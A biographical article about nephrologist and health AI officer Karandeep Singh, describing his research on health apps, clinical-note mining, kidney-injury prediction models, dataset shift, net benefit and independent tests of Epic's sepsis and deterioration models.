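# Karandeep Singh: nephrologist, informatics researcher and health AI officer

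## Medical training and the move into informatics, to 2015

Karandeep Singh is a nephrologist (a kidney specialist) and informatics researcher who studies whether artificial intelligence tools work in the hospitals that use them. He has been chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, the University of California San Diego's hospital system, since December 2023. He is also an associate professor in biomedical informatics at the university and holds the Joan and Irwin Jacobs endowed chair in digital health innovation. He is known mostly for independent tests of commercial software, especially a 2021 study of a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a leading US vendor of hospital records software, sells the model. UC San Diego Health's announcement of his appointment, *Karandeep Singh, MD, Named Inaugural Chief Health AI Officer* (2023), lists policy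 documents that cite his research, including the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

Singh earned a bachelor's in cell and molecular biology, with a minor in philosophy, from the University of Michigan in 2004 and his MD there in 2008. He then trained in internal medicine at UCLA Medical Center, finishing his residency in June 2011 and staying for a year as chief resident. He spent the next three years in Boston, where he studied biomedical informatics (how to store, analyze and use medical data) alongside nephrology. According to his UC San Diego faculty profile, *Karandeep Singh*, he completed a program in clinical effectiveness at Harvard's school of public health in 2013, a master's in biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School in May 2015, and a nephrology fellowship at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital in August 2015.

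In an interview for Health Data Management's *UC San Diego Health seeks to better manage AI integration* (2024), Singh said that he wrote software both in medical school and as a resident. He digitized the residency's teaching materials and built a way to send one message to many colleagues' pagers at once. In a podcast interview, NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *From Clinician to Chief Health AI Officer* (2025), he traced his move into informatics to early experiments with code.

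Singh has said that the mathematics of nephrology drew him to the field. Nephrologists routinely use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys are filtering, and they calculate how fast they can safely correct a patient's sodium level. Singh describes a turning point when a mentor contrasted being the AI expert in one specialty with working on AI for all of medicine. He later published on topics including sepsis, surgery and eye infections, while continuing to write about kidneys.

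### A checklist and a survey of health apps

One of his first informatics-related papers, from 2014, was about a test of a checklist for chronic kidney disease, the gradual loss of kidney function, and involved no AI. Mallika Mendu, a kidney specialist at the Brigham, led the study, and Singh was the fourth of seven authors. The team built the checklist into the electronic health record, the software that holds a hospital's patient charts, orders and results, so that a primary care doctor would see the main treatment guidelines during the visit. Thirteen primary care providers took part for one year, and four of them used the checklist.

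Patients of those four providers more often had the yearly test for protein in the urine and had their phosphate and parathyroid hormone checked. More of them took the blood pressure drugs that protect the kidney, received influenza and pneumococcal vaccines, and reached the target for long-term blood sugar. Mendu said in an interview, *Chronic Kidney Disease Checklist Improves Primary Care Management* (2014), that the differences held after adjustment for age, stage of disease and provider assignment. But with only four providers, a couple of unusually conscientious doctors could account for much of the effect. Most of the measures also concern what the doctor did, and a year is a short time in which to see whether anyone's kidneys lasted longer. Mendu called for a randomized study in several clinics over several years.

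Singh's larger early project was on smartphone apps for people with chronic illness. His senior collaborator was David Bates, then chief innovation officer at the Brigham. The group first reviewed the existing evidence in *Patient-Facing Mobile Apps to Treat High-Need, High-Cost Populations* (Singh, Drouin and colleagues, 2016), screening 7,301 titles and abstracts and keeping 175 studies. The median study had 31 participants. The app's developers had done the research themselves in 61.1% of the studies, and only 20.6% measured a clinical outcome, such as a change in blood sugar control, rather than how much people used or liked the app. The reviewers could not find the app in the Apple or Google store for 122 of the 175 studies, often because the article never named it.

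Some of those percentages are less reliable than they look. One reviewer extracted the data from most articles. When two reviewers read the same 37, their agreement on whether a study had considered a clinical outcome had a kappa of 0.43 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Even if the true share were double the reported 20.6%, most of the studies would not have considered a clinical outcome.

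Singh, Bates and colleagues then assessed the apps themselves in a February 2016 brief for the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation. They searched the Apple and Android app stores with 26 terms such as "asthma" and "heart failure" and took the first 50 results for each. After they removed duplicates and apps that were irrelevant or meant for clinicians, 376 Apple and 569 Android apps remained. They judged 43% of the Apple apps and 27% of the Android apps possibly useful. The Android share was low largely because developers had not updated 200 of those apps since before 2014.

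The brief also lists criteria for evaluating apps more closely, grouped under patient engagement, quality and safety. The safety criterion includes how an app handles dangerous information. The group's example was T2 Mood Tracker, a US Department of Defense app for tracking depression and anxiety. The app offered no guidance on what to do next, whether a user reported feeling "good" or being severely depressed and unsafe, though it did contain an emergency number in a separate section of local resources.

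The full evaluation appeared in *Health Affairs* in December 2016 and covered 137 highly rated or frequently recommended apps, which the team had tested in 2015. The *American Journal of Managed Care* reported that one clinician and one nonclinician among the authors assessed each app. According to the University of Michigan guide to the study's data, the nonclinicians filled in a ten-item usability scale, while the clinicians rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the app.

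Reviewers entered a very high blood pressure, a very low blood sugar or a suicidal mood to see how the apps responded. Of the 121 apps that accepted health entries, 28 (23%) responded appropriately, meaning with a warning as urgent as the danger, a standard that leaves room for judgment. According to the university's release, carried in Medical Xpress' *A missed app-ortunity* (2016), the team also found that app store ratings were a poor guide to whether an app was usable or a physician would recommend it. Half of the apps let patients share data by ordinary email, and only one could send data directly to the electronic health record.

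Singh partly blamed clinicians, who he thought still treated an app as a paper diary to review at the next appointment. He wanted models of care in which a blood pressure of 250, uploaded at three in the morning, "gets prompt attention." That would require someone awake to receive the warning who knows what to do about it, as well as a better app.

### Searching clinical notes for predictors of kidney failure

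Singh told Health Data Management that for his master's thesis he used natural language processing, software that analyzes ordinary text, to find risk factors for disease in clinical notes. A 2015 abstract listed under *Singh, Karandeep* in Harvard's research repository, DASH, matches the thesis in subject, method and year, though the repository does not label it a thesis. His co-authors on the abstract were Bates, Gary Curhan and Sushrut Waikar, who had also worked on the checklist.

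Singh's group drew its candidate risk factors for kidney failure from doctors' notes, whereas researchers usually choose a few in advance. Of 9,817 patients seen in the Brigham's nephrology clinics between January 2004 and June 2014, 4,682 met the study's criteria. Software extracted medical concepts from each patient's notes for the year before the first visit, and the researchers tested each concept separately for a link with later kidney failure.

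Death complicates such an analysis. Many patients with kidney disease die of something else first, and a patient who has died can no longer go on to kidney failure. Singh's group therefore used a regression that treats death as a competing risk. It keeps patients who have died in the comparison group, so that the estimates relate to the share of all patients who actually reach kidney failure. In simplified form the model is

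$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta c + \gamma L}$$

where $h(t)$ is the rate of kidney failure at time $t$ in this special sense, $h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate, $c$ is 1 if the notes contain the concept and 0 if they do not, and $L$ is the patient's score on the Tangri equation, an established formula for predicting kidney failure. The quantity of interest is $e^{\beta}$, the hazard ratio. A value of 2 means that the concept goes with a doubled rate among patients whose Tangri scores are equal. Including $L$ matters a great deal, because without it the search would mostly rediscover that people with bad kidneys have notes about bad kidneys.

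Testing so many concepts also produces some false positives. The group set a false discovery rate of 5%, so about one in twenty of the concepts it declared significant should be there by chance. In the 2015 version, 107 concepts were associated with a higher risk before adjustment for the Tangri score, and 31 were after adjustment. The researchers judged 22 of the 31 medically plausible.

The journal version of December 2016 required at least five notes per patient, which helped reduce the group to 4,013, yet it reported 960 concepts before adjustment and 885 after. These counts are not fully comparable with the 2015 figures, which include only concepts associated with higher risk. But the increase from 31 to 885 suggests that the number of concepts found depended heavily on how the researchers set up the search. At a 5% false discovery rate, about 44 of the 885 would be chance findings,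 and the results would not show which ones.

Mentions of high-dose vitamin C and fast food stood out, with adjusted hazard ratios of 5.48 (95% confidence interval 2.80 to 10.70) and 4.34 (2.55 to 7.40), respectively. A 2025 scoping review, *Artificial intelligence in chronic kidney disease management*, cites both as examples of what text analysis can find. The vitamin C result has a plausible mechanism, because the body turns part of a large dose into oxalate, which can form crystals in the kidney. The fast food result is harder to interpret, because it may reflect diet or income, or perhaps doctors asking about meals when a patient was already getting worse. Clinicians choose what to write in their notes, and controlling the false discovery rate does not correct the bias this creates. Singh and his co-authors wrote in 2015 that the findings needed validation at a separate center.

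### How to judge a predictive model

A predictive model goes beyond a list of predictors. It is a program that turns a patient's data into a score for the risk of some event. Most of Singh's later work consists of checking such models, using a few measures that an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom fall ill, and a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom fall ill.

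| | Fell ill | Stayed well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event that the model flags, in this case 30 of 50, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the event, in this case 30 of 100, or 30%. Sensitivity matters most to the patient the model might miss, while positive predictive value matters most to the nurse who has to answer the alerts.

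Sensitivity and positive predictive value both depend on the alert threshold, the score at or above which the system notifies staff. If the hospital lowers the threshold without changing the model, the model might flag 250 patients and catch 40 of the 50. Sensitivity rises to 80%, but positive predictive value drops to 16%, and staff answer 210 false alarms instead of 70.

Researchers therefore also use a measure that does not depend on the threshold, usually the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the event above a random patient without it. The example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and the AUC is the share that the model ranks correctly, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

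Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can rank patients well and still get their risks badly wrong. If every score were halved, the AUC would not change, but a patient correctly given a 20% risk would now be given 10%. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each, about ten of them should have the event.

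All of these figures depend on the patients and the hospital as well as the software. If the invented model were used at a hospital where only 20 in 1,000 patients fall ill, and it still caught 60% of the ill and wrongly flagged the same proportion of the well, it would find 12 patients and raise about 72 false alarms. Its positive predictive value would be roughly 14%, less than half of what it was. In practice sensitivity may shift too, since doctors elsewhere order different tests and write different notes. This is why researchers do external validation, which means testing a model on patients from outside the data used to build it.

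Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a federal fellowship project at the University of Michigan from December 2015 without naming the investigator. The project's researchers had a plan of this kind for kidney failure. They would build a model from the notes of patients at the Brigham's nephrology clinic, then test it on patients at Massachusetts General and compare it there with an existing prediction model.

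## Research, teaching and editorial work from the Michigan faculty years

Singh moved to the University of Michigan after his Boston fellowship ended in August 2015. His Commonwealth Fund profile lists him as assistant professor of learning health sciences and assistant professor of medicine in the nephrology division, both at the medical school. By July 2022 he also held appointments in urology and information, according to a podcast, *How Academia Can Make an Impact* (2022).

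Accounts of his final rank at Michigan differ. Harvard Medical School's faculty page, *Karandeep Singh, MD, MMSc*, lists him as an assistant professor until he left for San Diego. The title page of Cao's Michigan dissertation, *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (2024), which Singh co-chaired, lists him as an associate professor. But he had left by then, and associate professor is also his rank at UC San Diego, so the title page does not settle whether Michigan promoted him.

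At Michigan he directed a lab called Machine Learning for Learning Health Systems. A learning health system studies its own care and uses the findings to change it. Two papers on UC San Diego's list of his publications illustrate this cycle. In 2018 he and seven colleagues wrote about using a learning health system to reduce emergency department visits. In 2021 he co-authored a paper on a randomized trial of "hotspotting," which uses a predictive model to identify people for extra help before they need emergency care.

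He also kept working with clinical notes, as he had in Boston. He and Maria Woodward, a Michigan eye specialist, built software that extracts descriptions of microbial keratitis, an infection of the cornea, from electronic health records.

### Showing patients what similar men chose

A man with newly diagnosed prostate cancer can often choose between surgery, radiation and surveillance, which means regular tests with treatment only if the cancer progresses. The commentary *Patient centered care for prostate cancer* (Wong and Shayegan, 2019) cites a trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiation. After a median of ten years, few men in any group had died of the cancer, and there was no statistically significant difference between the groups. Surgery and radiation made progression and spread less common but caused more complications, so the right choice depends a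 good deal on which of these risks a man minds more.

Singh was the senior author on a project that let men with prostate cancer see which treatments similar men had chosen. He said in The Asian Age's *Online tool can help men make prostate cancer treatment choices* that good resources for shared decisions already existed, but none showed patients this information. The project drew on the Michigan Urological Surgery Improvement Collaborative (MUSIC), a group of urology practices that keep a joint registry of men with prostate cancer. The urologists Gregory Auffenberg and Khurshid Ghani were the first two authors listed.

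Auffenberg, Ghani and colleagues (2019) built the askMUSIC tool using the records of 7,543 men from 45 practices between 2015 and 2017. Of these men, 45% had surgery, 30% chose surveillance, 17% had radiation, 5.6% had hormone-lowering treatment and 1.8% chose watchful waiting, a less intensive form of observation. The group used the records of two-thirds of the men to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. On the website, a man enters about eight facts, including his age, biopsy results, weight and whether he has diabetes, and the program estimates how likely men like him were to choose each treatment.

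In the remaining third of the men, the model predicted choices with an AUC of 0.81, using a version of the measure that handles more than two outcomes. These 2,527 men were registry patients whose records the group had held back for testing, although The Asian Age reported that they had tried out the tool. The study did not test whether seeing the predictions helps anyone choose.

Showing patients what others chose also carries a risk. Wong and Shayegan pointed out that the recorded choices partly reflect what each doctor offered. If Michigan urologists operated too readily in those years, the tool would present their habit to the next patient as the preference of men like him. Wong and Shayegan also noted that the model used only about a quarter of the registry's 29,862 men, because the group wanted recent cases, and that choices elsewhere probably differ. Surveillance was becoming more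 common, so even in Michigan the predictions would go out of date unless someone retrained the model.

### Dataset shift

The general name for this problem is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use, which makes the model perform worse. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and six colleagues, including Singh, wrote about it in a 2021 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. Its main example came from Michigan, where the hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed what a fever was likely to mean.

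The letter sorts the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behavior. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives the study behind each example. One model predicted deaths in intensive care well until the hospital switched to data software that recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Another, which predicted outcomes for rheumatoid arthritis patients, had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital but 0.74 at a public one. In the behavior category, recorded sepsis cases at least doubled almost immediately after new billing rules were introduced, while the recorded death rate dropped. A model trained on the older records would have learned the sepsis label from a different set of patients.

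Changes in doctors' habits can affect a model even when no one thinks of those habits as data. The supplement cites a study of laboratory tests in which, for up to 86% of the tests, the time a doctor ordered the test was more informative to a model than the result. If a hospital adds such a test to a standard bundle of orders, every patient gets it, and the order no longer indicates that a doctor was worried.

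To catch such failures, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that doctors and nurses report predictions that conflict with their own judgment, and that an AI governance committee track changes in software, patients and accuracy. In a new setting, they suggest first running the model silently, so that it scores real patients but staff don't see the scores. The remedies are mostly retraining the model, recalibrating it or switching it off.

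The letter is a checklist backed by examples, and the group did not test whether clinicians who use it notice shifts sooner. When Singh's lab moved a kidney model from one health system to another, it found that some shifts would be very hard to notice from the bedside.

### Moving a kidney-injury model between health systems

Acute kidney injury is a rapid loss of kidney function that complicates 10% to 20% of hospital admissions. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, when some of the damage may already be permanent. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, published a model that predicted the injury up to 48 hours ahead with an AUC of 0.921. The data came from 703,782 patients of the Veterans Affairs (VA) health system, 94% of them men. DeepMind did not release the model, and the VA had not put it into use.

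Jie Cao, a doctoral student in Singh's lab, led an attempt to rebuild DeepMind's model and test it elsewhere. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2022, with Singh as senior author, and forms a chapter of Cao's dissertation. DeepMind's main model was a neural network, which the VA's computers could not train efficiently. Cao's group therefore approximated another model DeepMind had tested, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees that had reached 0.889. This method adds small trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

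The group used data from 278,813 veterans at 118 hospitals, with 64% for training, 16% for deciding when to stop adding trees and 20% for testing. Training stopped at 160 trees. Every six hours, for up to seven days, the model used 1,467 predictors, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drugs given, to estimate the chance of each stage of kidney injury in the next 48 hours. Stage 1 is a creatinine rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL or to 1.5 times the patient's baseline, stage 2 is a rise to two to three times baseline, and stage 3 is a rise to more than three times baseline, a creatinine level of 4.0 mg/dL, or dialysis.

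The model's AUC for any kidney injury was 0.820 in the VA test patients and 0.847 in 99,248 hospitalizations at Michigan, where half the patients were women. For stage 2 or worse, the AUC fell from 0.774 at the VA to 0.655 at Michigan. The model also overestimated risk at every stage at Michigan, more so for women. Even within the VA, the AUC ranged from 0.615 to 0.985 depending on the hospital.

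The group then continued training the model on a separate set of Michigan patients, adding just ten trees. The AUC for stage 2 or worse at Michigan rose from 0.655 to 0.818. The results for stage 3 or worse, where the sexes had differed most, were as follows:

| Test patients | Model | AUC, women | AUC, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Original, 160 trees | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Michigan | Extended, 170 trees | 0.855 | 0.886 |
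| VA | Original, 160 trees | 0.711 | 0.839 |
| VA | Extended, 170 trees | 0.691 | 0.828 |

The ten trees improved the model's performance for both sexes at Michigan and halved the gap between them, but did not help women at the VA. Cao's group reasoned that training on more women should have helped in both places if the original model had done badly for women only because its training data included too few of them. The group also resampled the Michigan women to match VA women on average age, share who were white, and rates of chronic kidney disease and heart failure. The model still did about as well for the matched women as for Michigan women generally. The group concluded that differences in how the VA treats women were a more likely cause than differences in the women themselves.

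That conclusion rests on very few patients. Only 94 women in the whole VA cohort progressed to stage 3 or worse, so the test set, a fifth of the cohort, would have contained about 19 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the original model's AUC in these women was 0.652 to 0.770. The gap between the sexes at the VA grew by only about one percentage point after the update, which is too little to show that the update made things worse. Cao's group acknowledged that the low number of events could have distorted the result. The matching also covered just four characteristics. The evidence that local retraining worked at Michigan is much stronger, although retraining lowered the AUC there for injury requiring dialysis from 0.956 to 0.935.

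This study tested a rebuilt version of DeepMind's model, not the original. The rebuilt version lacked billing codes and used fewer than half as many predictors, which may be why it scored 0.820 at the VA rather than 0.889. Cao's group published both of its versions so other hospitals can test them. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao described the extra training as a workaround for hospitals that lack the time or expertise to build a model from scratch.

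Another study in the dissertation found that adding urine output, a standard sign of kidney trouble, to an already detailed model barely improved its predictions. A further study, with the anesthesiologist Michael Mathis, examined kidney injury after heart surgery. It found that models trained at a single hospital did worse than models trained across many hospitals, and that a method that let hospitals contribute without sharing patient records did about as well as pooling all the data. Singh and Mathis have continued to work on the subject, and Singh is one of the principal investigators on a federal grant from 2022 to 2027 to reduce such injuries.

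### What a model is worth when staff are short

An AUC, even a high one in the right hospital, does not say whether acting on a model does more good than harm. For that, researchers can calculate the net benefit, which Andrew Vickers, a statistician at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, helped to develop:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, $TP$ the number of flagged patients who have the event (true positives), $FP$ the number of flagged patients who do not (false positives), and $p$ the risk threshold, the lowest risk at which a doctor would intervene. The threshold determines how much false positives count against true positives. A doctor whose threshold is 10% accepts nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so each false positive subtracts a ninth of what a true positive adds.

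Suppose a model with a 10% threshold flags 260 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of those flagged have the event while 200 do not. The net benefit is 0.06 − 0.2 × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.038. A model that flagged 38 patients with the event and no one else would have the same net benefit.

The calculation assumes that staff can act on all 260 flags. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) drops that assumption. Nigam Shah is an informatics researcher at Stanford, and Vickers had earlier worked with Singh on converting scores between questionnaires for sexual and urinary symptoms. The three use the term "realized net benefit" for what a hospital can achieve within its limits, which they divide into two kinds. An absolute limit is a fixed capacity, such as three free intensive care beds. Under a relative limit, the hospital can add capacity at some sacrifice,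 for example by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Because of that sacrifice, each false positive carries a heavier penalty.

Their idea can be applied to the invented case. Suppose staff can treat only 100 of the 260 flagged patients. If they choose patients without regard to score, they should reach about 23 of the 60 who have the event. If they start with the highest scores, they might reach 35. Now suppose the hospital opens 50 more places, but these are so expensive that they are worth using only above a 20% risk. Each false positive there then offsets 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of a true positive. Suppose 12 of the next 50 patients have the event.

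| Patients treated | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 260 flagged | 60 | 200 | 0.038 |
| 100, regardless of score | 23 | 77 | 0.014 |
| 100 with the highest scores | 35 | 65 | 0.028 |
| The same 100, plus 50 in costlier places | 47 | 103 | 0.030 |

The staff shortage removes more than half of the model's value if staff ignore the scores, and about a quarter if they use them. The 50 extra places recover only a little of that value because the 38 false positives among them offset most of the gain. Also opening costlier places for the last 110 flagged patients, 13 of whom have the event, would do net harm (0.013 − 0.097 × 0.25, or about −0.011), although treating them in ordinary places would have been worthwhile.

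A hospital can do this calculation before it starts using a model, and may find that it needs more nurses rather than a better model. The result depends on the chosen value of $p$ and on the assumption that intervening helps the patients who are correctly flagged. Singh and colleagues illustrated their method with a hypothetical model for intensive care admission, so they did not show its value in a working hospital.

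### Teaching, software and reporting guidelines

Singh has taught health data science to graduate and doctoral students, and Harvard Medical School lists him on the faculty pages of its corporate learning program. In 2023, he also published a case-based introduction to risk prediction for kidney specialists with Cao and another trainee, Emily Balczewski. His programming work includes Tidier.jl, an open-source package for Julia, a language designed for fast numerical computing. The package's commands are modeled on the tidyverse, a popular set of data analysis tools for the R language.

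He has also helped write guidance on reporting and judging medical AI. In 2020 he, Andrew Beam and the Michigan cardiologist Brahmajee Nallamothu published an article on making machine learning papers in clinical journals more informative. He was later a named author of TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for studies that develop or test a predictive model. Researchers use it to report where their data came from, how they built and tested the model, and how well it performed, so that others can check the work.

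Singh is also a named author of PROBAST+AI (2025), which is for reviewers and others who have to judge the quality of a study, since a complete report can still describe a poor one. They use it to assess how well the researchers developed the model, whether flaws in the testing could have biased the results, and whether the patients and outcomes fit the intended use.

DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the stage when clinicians first use an AI system on real patients, usually in a small study. It recommends that authors report errors, harms and how staff used the system, including when they departed from the system's advice. Singh is not a named author, but the paper is on his UC San Diego publication list, probably because he belonged to the expert group also credited in the byline. In 2023 he and five co-authors published an editorial in *Frontiers in Digital Health* on best practices for developing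 AI software and bringing it into health care.

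## The Clinical Intelligence Committee and the tests of Epic's models

In 2018 Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, set up a committee to oversee the AI tools used in its clinics and hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *A crash course in AI* describes it as one of the first academic medical centers to do so. Singh joined the Clinical Intelligence Committee while it was still "nascent," he told Siwicki in the interview *Accountability for all artificial intelligence used by a health system*. He later became its chair and the health system's associate chief medical information officer for artificial intelligence. Neither the interview nor UC San Diego Health's announcement of his next job gives dates for these roles, but he held the AI post before he left in December 2023. By March 2025 Michael Burns, an anesthesiologist, held both positions, according to the University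 of Michigan Faculty Senate's *Medical Affairs Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025).

The committee's rules are in Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*. The version posted in 2026 names Burns as chair, so the rules may have differed in Singh's time. Under this charter, anyone who wants to introduce an AI tool should get the committee's endorsement before asking for IT support or deploying the tool. The committee looks for a demonstrated need, an executive sponsor, a technical owner, good documentation and no added bias. Its chairs first check whether the hospital or one of its vendors already has something similar, and whether there are reliable data for testing the tool.

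The committee decides whether to run a newly requested model silently first. After six months, it decides whether the model is fit for clinical use. It can also run several similar models silently to compare them.

To endorse a tool, the committee needs a unanimous vote of the voting members present, and at least six of the nine voting units, which include nursing, radiology, pathology and ethics, must attend. But the charter sets no schedule for retesting tools that staff already use, and the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model became clear after Michigan Medicine had switched it on.

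### The 2021 test of the sepsis model

Sepsis plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and its early signs are vague. Epic built its sepsis model from the records of about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a penalized logistic regression, which gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight and converts the weighted total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 20 minutes. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, so the model is less likely to fit chance patterns.

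Epic's evaluation tools made the model look useful, and Michigan Medicine switched it on in one or two units. The hospital's sepsis committee then noticed that the model was detecting sepsis late. Singh's team retested it against the hospital's own timestamps for when patients became septic. If the recorded start of sepsis is too late, a warning that arrives after treatment has begun can still look like a correct prediction.

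The team published its evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021, with Andrew Wong as first author and Singh as senior author. Several of their co-authors also appear in the committee's current charter, including Carleen Penoza, a nursing informatics leader, and Justin Pestrue, who worked on hospital quality.

The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). It left out hospitalizations in which the model could have sent alerts, so that the alerts would not affect the results. Because experts disagree on how to define sepsis, the team used a composite definition that included patients who met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or who had a sepsis diagnosis with signs of both body-wide inflammation and organ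 dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalizations (7%) involved sepsis.

The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team used an alert threshold of 6, which the hospital had chosen from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Dai and Pratte (2021) reported in *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis* that, at this threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33%, and its positive predictive value was 12%.

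The team also looked at how much the model would have added to what clinicians were already doing. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. The other 660 or so flagged patients with sepsis received timely antibiotics without its help. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose treatment was late.

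The alert burden depends on how a hospital uses the scores. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports the study's finding that staff would evaluate 15 patients for each sepsis case if the model alerted only once per patient, although a positive predictive value of 12% implies about eight. If staff instead rechecked patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would evaluate 109 patients for each case.

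### Epic's reply and the missing outcomes

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold. It said a higher one, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The right threshold depends on who responds to the alerts. But the hospital's threshold was within Epic's own range and caught only about a third of the cases, and a higher one would have caught even fewer. Changing the threshold also doesn't affect the AUC.

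Singh and Epic disagreed more substantially over the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said Epic was not wrong in its analysis, but "we differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." He considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes alone, too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Billing codes can show that a patient had sepsis during a hospital stay, but they don't reliably show the hour it began.

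Epic also pointed to a study that linked its system to lower sepsis mortality, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Singh has criticized the Michigan study for not measuring patient outcomes. Whether a model saves lives depends on whether staff act on its alerts as well as on its accuracy, so one with a mediocre AUC could still save lives if its alerts made nurses look at the right few patients sooner. The Michigan team had left out the hospitalizations in which alerts were possible, so its data could not show whether the alerts reduced deaths. The study does show that Michigan Medicine had little reason to expect much help from them.

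### Epic's models during the pandemic

Singh's group had meanwhile tested another Epic product, the Epic Deterioration Index. It scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes on their risk of soon dying or needing intensive care or resuscitation. Hospitals were using it for COVID-19 patients, with very different thresholds, although no one had published an independent test of it in any patients. Michigan Medicine had run it since late 2018 without showing clinicians the scores.

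In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Singh, Valley and colleagues studied 392 COVID-19 hospitalizations between March 9 and May 20, 2020. They excluded patients admitted directly to intensive care. In 103 of the hospitalizations (26%), the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died in the hospital. The model's AUC for predicting these outcomes was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84).

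At a threshold of 68.8, the index flagged 14% of the hospitalizations, and 74% of those patients deteriorated. The median warning was 24 hours, but a quarter of them had less than an hour and a half. Sensitivity was only 39%, so a hospital relying on the index alone would have missed most of the patients who got worse. The group also chose the threshold using results from these same patients, so the 74% is probably somewhat too high.

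The index was worse at finding patients who could safely move to a less intensive setting, such as a field hospital. Among 286 patients who were still in the hospital after 48 hours and had not deteriorated, its AUC was 0.65. A tenth of those it placed in the low-risk group deteriorated later. The size of that group is unclear, because the paper gives it as 14 patients, or 13%, but 14 of 286 is 5%, and the paper's other figures imply about 50.

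The index also varied widely from one reading to the next, partly because it uses only the latest value of each measurement. Singh and Valley's group therefore recommended checking whether a patient had ever crossed a threshold. They found no difference in scores by race or sex, but the sample, in which 43% of the hospitalizations were of Black patients, was too small to rule out bias.

Some of the same researchers worked on alternatives to Epic's models. Singh co-wrote a 2022 study in the *BMJ*, with Fahad Kamran as first author, that developed a deterioration model for COVID-19 patients and tested it at several sites. Another Michigan group built a model called PICTURE. Michigan Medicine reported that, in COVID-19 patients, PICTURE produced 17% fewer false alarms per true alarm than Epic's index.

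In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), on which Singh was senior author, examined whether the number of alerts had actually risen at hospitals in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Boston and St. Louis. The researchers aligned each hospital's data by the week of its first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

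| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. That alone would raise the share of patients with an alert but not the total number of alerts, which rose by 43%, so the nurses were right about the volume. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the increase could have come from dataset shift, in which a model gets worse because its patients have changed, from correct alerts about a larger number of very sick people, or both. Even correct alerts might not have suited the way hospitals responded to sepsis, because many had designed that response around bacterial infection.

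### Differences between hospitals

Most of this evidence about accuracy came from one hospital. A 2023 research letter by Patrick Lyons, Singh and five colleagues compared the sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using data from more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

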